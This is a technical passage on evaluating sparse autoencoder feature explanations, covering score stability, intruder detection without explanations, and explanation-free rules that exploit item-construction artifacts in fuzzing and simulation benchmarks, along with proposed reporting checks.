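$$\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}{n}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations (0.201 and 0.225), *n* is the number of features (256) and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the features were different for each explainer, ρ would be 0 and the standard error 0.019. With the ICC of 0.44 as a rough value for ρ, it is 0.014, and the lead of 0.037 is 2.6 standard errors instead of 2.0.

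Even with pairing, this standard error covers the choice of features but not the draw of items, which could suit one explainer better. The explanations may also differ in length, and limiting both explainers to ten words lowered their simulation and detection scores on Apertus. A fair comparison should therefore use the same items and explanation length for both explainers, and repeat the test over several draws. SAE architectures are harder to compare because their features can't be paired, but a study can still use the same corpus, scorer and rules for choosing features.

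### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers check a score before interpreting differences in it. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times, varying one setting, preferably the random draw. The score passes if its intraclass correlation (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the top-ranked features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. With five draws, the check took about 6,000 language model calls on Pythia and 4,000 on Apertus. None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model.

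The requirement for overlap is weak. Two random selections of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average, so a score can pass when fewer than one of its top ten features recurs. The ICC is the more demanding condition, and averaging over *m* draws can raise it:

$$\mathrm{ICC}_m = \frac{m \times \mathrm{ICC}}{1 + (m-1) \times \mathrm{ICC}}$$

For detection on Pythia, five draws would raise the ICC from 0.18 to 0.52. On Apertus, raising it from 0.07 to 0.5 would take 14 draws.

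The researchers also ask papers to report five things:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how they were chosen
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist omits the scorer and the rules for choosing features and negative examples, so another team could follow all of it and still run a different test.

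### Scoring features without explanations

We may not need explanations if the aim is to compare SAEs rather than explainers. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call a feature interpretable if a person can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't, even if nobody can describe the pattern.

In their main test, intruder detection, a person or language model sees five passages of 32 tokens and tries to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Four of the passages activate the feature and have the active tokens marked. The fifth activates other features but not this one, and has a similar number of randomly chosen tokens marked. For example, four passages might mention weights or lengths of time, while the fifth describes a dog on a walk. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation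 range, and the score is the average accuracy across all ten tenths.

The authors did the task themselves for 105 SAE features from SmolLM2, a small language model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Agreement between two people was 0.87, measured on 40 features with only three to five questions each. The choice of evaluator still matters, since Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ones.

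Paulo and Belrose found that human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing but only 0.48 with detection. This is almost the reverse of the reliability results, where detection did best and fuzzing worst. If two scores have independent errors, the square of their correlation can't exceed the reliability of either. Fuzzing's reliability would therefore be at least 0.59 in their study, far above the values van der Ben and colleagues found. The errors may not be fully independent, because both tests use marked tokens, but the result suggests that fuzzing can work well in a different pipeline. Paulo and Belrose also used 100 questions per feature, which should have reduced the noise.

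They also offer a test that needs much less computing. A small model turns each passage into a vector, and the test measures whether a new activating passage $q^+$ is closer to other activating passages $e_i^+$ than to non-activating ones $e_i^-$:

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^-)\right)$$

A corresponding formula applies to new passages that don't activate the feature. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores, the same as a large language model's intruder scores. However, the small model needed extra training first, and without it the correlation was 0.42. For this training, the researchers chose about 300 features that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so explanations still influenced the test indirectly. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025),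 reported a correlation of 0.48 on 56 features.

Removing explanations removes the effects of the explainer and the wording, but these were mostly smaller than the other effects. In van der Ben and colleagues' appendix, they account for 9% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while corpus and draw account for 88%. An intruder test still needs a corpus, a sample of passages and an evaluator, so it needs a stability check too. It also reveals little about what the subject model has learned, because a feature that fires on a single word passes easily, and SAEs find such features even in untrained networks.

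Intruder detection can't rank explainers, since a feature gets the same score whether GPT-4, a person or a token lookup table explains it. It can help locate a failure, though. If people reliably spot the intruder but an explanation of the same feature scores badly on the same passages, the feature has a recognizable pattern and the problem is probably the explanation or the scorer. If people can't spot the intruder either, a better explainer is unlikely to help much.

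## Scores that can be earned without reading the explanation

Intruder tests leave explanations out on purpose. Chen asked whether a program could also earn a good score on the ordinary tests without them.

The software that builds items for simulation, detection and fuzzing cuts each passage at some point, marks some of the tokens and stores the passages in some order. If it does any of this differently for passages that activate a feature (positives) and passages that don't (negatives), a simple rule may be able to tell the two apart. Chen calls such rules explanation-free. They can use token positions, marks and which passage a token belongs to, but not the explanation or the words of the passage.

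Chen tried to answer test items from four public sources using rules that ignore the explanation, and found a usable cue in three of the sources: fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, items built with the current code of EleutherAI's Delphi library, and the simulation sets that OpenAI released in 2023. Chen found none in the fourth, SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs. Its passages are also centred on the peak activation, but it uses them for detection, which shows the text without marks.

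### Negatives with too many marks

The largest test used an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Chen drew 500 of its features at random and collected 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. A run has about 20 positives and 5 negatives.

According to *eleuther_fuzz*, Neuronpedia's page on this score, the test marks the same proportion of tokens in negatives as in positives, but the code doesn't quite do this. In a positive, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. In a negative, it marks *n* tokens, where *n* is the average number of tokens with any activation in the positives, rounded up. The code therefore counts weakly activating tokens in positives towards *n* but doesn't mark them.

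Suppose each positive has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1. Only the first reaches the threshold of 3, so each positive has one mark. But *n* is 3, so each negative has three marks. In the real runs, negatives averaged 3.6 marks and positives 1.9.

Chen's count rule answers "yes" unless an item has exactly *n* marks. The software computes *n* from the activations of the positives, and Chen supplied this number to the rule. The rule then had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. For one feature, every negative had two marks and every positive had one, so the rule got all 25 items right.

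Supplying *n* gives a rule an advantage, because neither the scorer nor an outsider who sees only the items has *n*. So Chen also tried rules that work without it. One answers "yes" if an item has fewer marks than the most heavily marked item in the run. Another uses only the item being judged and answers "yes" if its marks form one unbroken span. Chen thought of both after seeing the first results, then wrote down their final form before testing them on 500 new features of the same SAE.

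| Test items | Rule | Balanced accuracy of the rule | Balanced accuracy of the stored scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, first 500 features | Count, given *n* | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 Small, first 500 features | Fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 Small, first 500 features | One unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 Small, 500 new features | Fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.902 | 0.844 |
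| GPT-2 Small, 500 new features | One unbroken span | 0.913 | 0.844 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | Count, given *n* | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | Fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | One unbroken span | 0.730 | 0.794 |

The preregistered result of 0.902 against 0.844 is the best evidence that a rule can beat the scorers without inside information, at least for this SAE. On Gemma, the second rule led by 0.044, but only 27 runs were available, so that lead could easily be chance.

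Chen tried a third rule, which answers "yes" if an item's mark count differs from the most common count in the run. It scored 0.173 on GPT-2. Because there are four times as many positives as negatives, the most common count usually belongs to the positives, so the rule gets most answers backwards. Reversing its answers would give 0.827, slightly below the language models' scores. A rule that ignores the explanation therefore has to fit the way the software builds its items, and a researcher who tries only one such rule may miss the cue.

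The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Neuronpedia uses a modified copy of an early version of Delphi. Chen ran that code on 2,030 stored runs, and its marks matched the reconstructed ones for all 50,699 items. The code also shuffles the items in an order that depends on *n*. It reproduced the stored order of every run with the right *n*, but of only 18% with *n* off by one. This supports the reconstruction, although nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version of the code produced the runs.

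The current version of Delphi has a different flaw. In passages of 32 tokens numbered from 0, it marks token 24 in every negative, but only 4.3% of positives have a mark there. Classifying a passage as positive when token 24 has no mark gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Centring the passages stops this rule from working, because it moves the peaks of the positives to token 24 as well. But the code also places other marks at predictable positions, and a rule based on one of those scored 0.994. Chen picked that rule after seeing the data, so its score is optimistic.

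### Peaks in the middle of the passage

Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 examples are 17 tokens long, and the software centres the activating ones on the token with the highest activation. In Chen's sample, 91.3% of activating examples peaked on the ninth token. A "simulator" that always predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the others had an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

We can see why by working out an ideal case. Suppose that there are 20 positives and 5 negatives, and that the only activations are on the central tokens of the positives, all equally strong. Of the 425 tokens, the rule correctly predicts 20 firings, raises 5 false alarms and is right about the other 400. The correlation is

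$$\frac{20 \times 400}{\sqrt{25 \times 20 \times 405 \times 400}} = \frac{8000}{9000} = 0.89$$

Real scores are lower because activations vary in strength and spread to neighbouring tokens. The formula does not use the explanation, so the rule's score is the same whether the explanation is excellent or useless.

Centring also affects fuzzing. The ninth token is nearly always marked in the positives but almost never in the negatives, because the software restarts its random number generator from the same seed and so picks the same positions each time. A rule that answers "yes" when the ninth token is marked scored 0.979 on the rebuilt items.

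Part of that score comes from the fixed seed. If the software chose positions at random, an average of 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would miss the centre about 79% of the time, and Chen calculates that the rule would score 0.880. That is above the language models' average of 0.838, but the rule would score higher than they do on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The Gemma runs don't have the position cue, because their passages are 127 tokens long and can peak anywhere, and the simulator that predicts the centre scores 0.003 on them.

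### Strongest passages at the start of the file

The remaining cue is the order of passages in the top-and-random sets from Bills and colleagues' study of GPT-2 XL. The released files list the five strongest passages first. For a sample of 400 neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the rest. This rule had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator using GPT-4's explanations, and it scored higher than the simulator on 287 of the 400 neurons.

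GPT-4 did not see the order of the file, so it can't have used this cue. Chen's result shows how much credit the test gives for identifying the passages that activate a neuron without identifying the tokens. The file happens to reveal those passages, but an explanation can legitimately provide the same information. If a neuron fires on one word in recipes, a simulator that predicts a moderate activation throughout every recipe is using correct information from the explanation "recipes". But a single correlation doesn't show whether a score comes from identifying the right passages or the right word.

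### Splitting the correlation in two

Chen separates the two kinds of credit with an exact formula. Let $a_{st}$ be the true activation of token *t* in passage *s*, and $\hat{a}_{st}$ the simulator's prediction. Let $\bar{a}_s$ be the average activation in passage *s*, and $\bar{a}$ the average over all tokens. We can write each activation as its passage average plus a deviation:

$$a_{st} = \bar{a}_s + w_{st}$$

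The predictions split in the same way, into $\bar{\hat{a}}_s$ and $\hat{w}_{st}$. Within each passage the deviations sum to zero, so multiplying them by anything that is constant within the passage and adding up gives zero. The mixed terms therefore vanish when we multiply activations by predictions, and the numerator of the correlation becomes

$$\sum_{s,t} w_{st}\hat{w}_{st} + \sum_s n_s(\bar{a}_s - \bar{a})(\bar{\hat{a}}_s - \bar{\hat{a}})$$

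where $n_s$ is the number of tokens in passage *s*. The total variation of the activations splits in the same way, into a part within passages and a part between them. Let $\eta^2$ be the share of that variation that lies between passages, and $\hat{\eta}^2$ the same share for the predictions. Dividing the numerator by the two standard deviations, suitably scaled, gives

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)} + r_b\,\eta\,\hat{\eta}$$

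Here $r_w$ is the correlation between the true and predicted deviations, which measures how well the simulator ranks tokens within a passage. The correlation $r_b$ is between the true and predicted passage averages, and it gives longer passages more weight.

In a small example, two passages of three tokens each have true activations of 6, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0. A simulator locates the activation in the right passage but can't narrow it to one of the first two tokens, so it predicts 3, 3, 0 and 0, 0, 0.

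| Quantity | True activations | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Passage averages | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Deviations in the first passage | 4, −2, −2 | 1, 1, −2 |
| Sum of squares within passages | 24 | 6 |
| Sum of squares between passages | 6 | 6 |
| Share between passages | $\eta^2$ = 0.2 | $\hat{\eta}^2$ = 0.5 |

The products of the deviations add up to 4 − 2 + 4 = 6, so $r_w$ = 6/√(24 × 6) = 0.5. The passage averages match exactly, so $r_b$ = 1. The formula gives

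$$r = 0.5\sqrt{0.8\times 0.5} + 1\times\sqrt{0.2}\sqrt{0.5} = 0.316 + 0.316 = 0.63$$

Half of the score therefore comes from identifying the passage, and half from partly identifying the token.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the score of any rule that predicts the same value throughout each passage. For such a rule, $\hat{\eta}$ = 1 and the first term is zero, so $r = r_b\,\eta$. Since $r_b$ can't exceed 1, the score can't exceed $\eta$. The rule reaches this limit when its predictions increase linearly with the true passage averages. In the example, predicting 2 for the whole first passage and 0 for the second gives a score of √0.2 ≈ 0.45.

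On the OpenAI neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, so the file-order rule's 0.227 is nearly four fifths of the maximum for such a rule. GPT-4's 0.160 is below this limit, although its simulator could in principle have exceeded it by finding the right tokens. The limit isn't a fair baseline, because reaching it requires the true average activation of each passage.

Sociologists have used the same algebra for decades. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* compared individuals with regions in the 1930 US census. Among individuals, the correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate was 0.118. Across the nine regions, the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.619. Similarly, a simulator can match the passage averages well and still rank the tokens within each passage badly.

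Chen's comparison of GPT-4 with a newer scorer, Jev, shows what the split adds. Jev is a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) explains that Jev returns a probability for each answer the user lists and writes no text. Chen asked it to rate each token on a ten-level scale and took the expected level as the prediction.

Given the same explanations and passages for the 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 more than GPT-4. Only 0.010 of that lead came from the term for ranking tokens within passages, and the other 0.027 from the term for telling passages apart. On a rank correlation over all tokens, Jev did not beat GPT-4 (0.074 against 0.083). Someone who needs to know exactly which tokens activate a neuron therefore has less reason to prefer Jev than the pooled scores suggest.

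### Whether the scorers use the cues

A rule can beat a language model on items that contain a cue even if the model never uses the cue. To test whether the stored scorers used the cue, Chen compared positives where it gives the wrong answer with other positives from the same run.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower for positive examples without a mark on the central token than for those with one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 4 points, within the margin of error. Gemini may have been using the position of the marks, or examples without a central mark may be harder to judge. If they are harder, it's odd that Llama's acceptance rate differed so little on the same items.

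Neither stored scorer seemed to use the number of marks, the cue behind the most striking result (0.969 against 0.838). Of the positives, 613 had the same number of marks as the negatives in their run. A scorer that relied on the count should have rejected more of these positives, but neither did.

A more direct test is to remove the cue and score the items again. Chen did this with matched marks, giving each negative the marks of a positive of the same length. To see why this works, let $q_+$ be the share of positives to which a rule answers "yes", and $q_-$ the share of negatives. Its balanced accuracy is

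$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + q_+ - q_-\right)$$

If a rule uses only the marks, the gap between $q_+$ and $q_-$ can't be larger than the total variation distance between the distributions of marks on positives and negatives. This distance is 0 when the two sets have the same mix of marks and 1 when they have none in common. If half the positives have one mark, and the other half and all the negatives have two, the distance is 0.5, so no rule that only counts marks can score above 0.75. If positives and negatives have the same mix, the limit is 0.5, which is chance.

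Matching the marks lowered the count rule's score from 0.969 to 0.499 and the centre rule's from 0.979 to 0.494. Llama 3.1 70B, which Chen ran locally, scored 0.861 before the change and only 0.001 lower after it, so its ability to judge these items didn't depend on the mark cues.

This agrees with Paulo and colleagues' finding that random explanations scored near chance on fuzzing. If their items had contained a similar cue and their scorer had used it, those explanations should have scored well above chance.

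Paulo and colleagues had reported that the larger of two Gemma 2 9B SAEs scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing, and Chen also tested whether the cues could explain this gap. When Chen scored features from these SAEs with the original and the matched marks, the gap changed by only 0.004 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.015). The cues therefore don't account for a gap of 0.03 with this scorer.

However, Chen's scorer did not reproduce the published gap. With the original marks, the larger SAE scored 0.025 lower than the smaller one, and with matched marks 0.021 lower. Both differences are within the margin of error. The experiment shows that removing the cues barely changes the gap, but it doesn't confirm that the larger SAE has better explanations.

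Gemini 2.0 Flash, the scorer that may have used the position cue, was no longer available for this test, so Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead. Gemma's score on the GPT-2 features was 0.028 higher without the cues, whereas a scorer that depended on them should have done worse. But this result covers only 386 of the 500 features, because the software couldn't read a quarter of Gemma's answers.

The cues are probably a bigger danger for scorers trained on such data. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on the stored 17-token examples. It scored 0.526 on new features with the explanations and 0.438, or 83% as much, when Chen trained it without them. The model trained without explanations still had the words as input, so it may have learned which words tend to activate features as well as where the peaks fall.

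### Whether the cues change rankings

Most people who use these scores care more about how features, explainers or SAEs rank than about the absolute values. A cue that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that helps some features more than others can distort it. Centring, for example, might give extra help to features that fire on a single token.

To test this, Chen needed text without the position cue. For 49 of the GPT-2 features, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text, with the activating token at a random position. Jev scored the features on both the stored examples and the new passages. Chen then compared two rank correlations:

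- between Jev's scores on the stored examples and the scores of the rule that always predicts the centre: 0.512
- between Jev's scores on the stored examples and its scores on the new passages: 0.732

Chen decided in advance to report harm to rankings only if the first correlation was clearly higher than the second. The difference (first minus second) was −0.221, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.06, so the result did not show harm.

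Passing this test is much weaker than showing that the cue did no harm. The test covered one scorer, one SAE and 49 features, and it reports harm only if the ranking follows the cue more closely than it follows the scores on clean text. In simulated rankings that mixed the two, the test first reported harm when the cue had a weight of 0.6, and did so reliably only from 0.7, so a cue with a smaller but still serious effect on the ranking could go undetected.

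Chen also tried to check the test on real data by planting a cue. Repeating the central token of each passage raised Jev's scores by an average of 0.063. Chen then used the raised scores for some or all of 43 features and ran the test again. With half the features affected, the test detected no harm in any of 200 random draws. But the planted cue had hardly changed the ranking. Even with all the features affected, the rank correlation with the clean scores was 0.895, so there was little harm to detect. We still don't know whether the test would detect a real reordering.

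The levels of the scores did differ. Jev averaged 0.478 on the stored examples and 0.331 on the new passages, and it scored higher on the stored ones for 44 of the 49 features. It would be natural to blame the centred peaks, but the two sets also differ in length and in the share of passages that don't activate the feature. Chen therefore cut the same text in four ways and had Jev score each version:

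| Passage length | Peak in the centre | Peak at a random position |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tokens | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| 64 tokens | 0.380 | 0.385 |

Shorter passages raised the score by an average of 0.084, while centring lowered it by 0.006, so centring doesn't explain Jev's higher scores on the stored examples. Simulation scores from passages of different lengths therefore aren't comparable, even with the same features and scorer.

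The evidence is weaker for comparisons between explainers. Explanations by GPT-4o mini beat those by GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.098 on the stored examples and by 0.062 on the new passages, but the smaller lead could be due to chance. Chen also asked whether the best of several explanations for a feature was the same on both sets. With only ten new passages per feature, the best explanation differed between two halves of the same set about as often as it differed between the two sets, so the data were not enough to tell.

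### A test without the position cue

Removing one cue can create another. In an earlier attempt, Chen joined four of the stored 17-token examples into one longer passage. This moved the peaks from the centre of the passage to the centres of the four pieces. A rule that predicted those four positions scored 0.496, and Jev scored 0.476.

The new passages avoid this problem. For each feature, Chen cut five passages around activating tokens, with a random number of tokens before the peak, and added five random passages. Predicting the centre scored 0.003. Chen also tried predicting each of the 64 positions for all features, and the best scored 0.015.

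Rebuilding activations in this way requires starting the input with the special token that marks the beginning of a text. GPT-2's vector at the first token was about 29 times as long as the others, and without the start token, that vector falls on a real word. Chen's recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.978 with Neuronpedia's with the start token and 0.082 without it.

The explanations helped Jev find the right tokens in the new passages. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the real explanation did better for 46 of the 49 features. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from ranking tokens within passages and 0.045 from telling passages apart.

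This result depends on Jev. Tang and Zheng note that TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data, and that Jev's answers can vary slightly when a user repeats a request. Chen treats Jev as proof that a scorer can pass such a test, without recommending it.

The finding is easier to check with an open model. Llama 3.1 8B, used as a simulator with OpenAI's original type of prompt, scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. It scored much lower than Jev, but most of its score also depended on having the right explanation. In a separate test on the OpenAI neurons, two open models of the same type as Jev scored 0.012 and 0.000, no better than with shuffled explanations. Comparing real explanations with shuffled ones can therefore identify a scorer that doesn't work.

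### The proposed standard

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{score}(f, e) > S_G \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(f, \tilde{e}) \le S_G$$

*f* is the scorer, *e* is the real explanation and $\tilde{e}$ is a shuffled one. $S_G$ is the best score that any rule from a set chosen beforehand achieves on the same items without using the explanation. The first condition requires the scorer to do better than these rules can by exploiting how the items were constructed. The second requires this advantage to disappear when the explanation is replaced with another feature's, which rules out a scorer that succeeds by recognising the kind of text that activates most features.

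The table applies the two conditions to Chen's results. The first three rows use the best rule Chen found, whether or not Chen had chosen it beforehand.

| Test | Scorer | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation | Best explanation-free rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, original marks | Stored scorers | 0.838 | Not tested | 0.979 |
| Simulation, OpenAI neurons | GPT-4 | 0.160 | Not tested | 0.227 |
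| Simulation, OpenAI neurons | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 |
| Simulation, new passages | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Simulation, new passages | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

A scorer can use the explanations and still fail the standard. On the OpenAI neurons, Jev's score fell from 0.197 to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the explanations, so it was clearly using them. It fails because the file-order rule did better. Whether a scorer passes also depends on the items. Llama 3.1 70B scored about 0.86 on fuzzing whether or not the marks were matched, but it fails the first condition on the original items and passes it on the matched ones.

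How convincing a pass is also depends on which rules were tried. On the OpenAI neurons, a rule that predicts the centre of each passage scored 0.004. A researcher who tried only that rule would conclude that GPT-4 had easily met the first condition, and would miss the file order.

The conditions also need a margin for error. Llama 3.1 8B strictly fails the second one because 0.019 is higher than 0.015, but a difference this small means nothing with 49 features. The gap between 0.194 and 0.019 is much more informative. A paired comparison of the real and shuffled explanations, with an interval, would be a better test than a strict cut-off.

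A shuffled explanation is also easy to beat, since it usually describes an unrelated subject. Beating it can show that an explanation is roughly right, but not that its details are correct. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses a harder control with 80 artificial features whose correct explanations are known. It compares each correct explanation with one that names the same trigger but reverses which of two scenes activates the feature more strongly. The test also varies the order of the scenes, so that their position doesn't reveal which activation is stronger. A scorer that can tell correct explanations from shuffled ones could still miss such a reversal.

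Chen recommends four checks for benchmarks:

1. **Report the best explanation-free rule beside every score.** Such rules need no language model, so they add almost nothing to the cost of a study.
2. **Cut passages at random positions around the peak, and include the start token when computing activations.** This removes the position cue, but not the difference between activating and random passages.
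3. **Give negatives the same mix of marks as positives.** The marks then can't help a rule that ignores the text.
4. **Report the part of a simulation score that comes from within passages.** On top-and-random sets, this separates finding the right tokens from recognising the right kind of passage.

Researchers can apply the first and last checks to published results if the individual predictions and activations are available, as they are for OpenAI's neurons. The other two checks require new test items. For fuzzing, that means running the scorer again, because its old answers apply only to the old marks.
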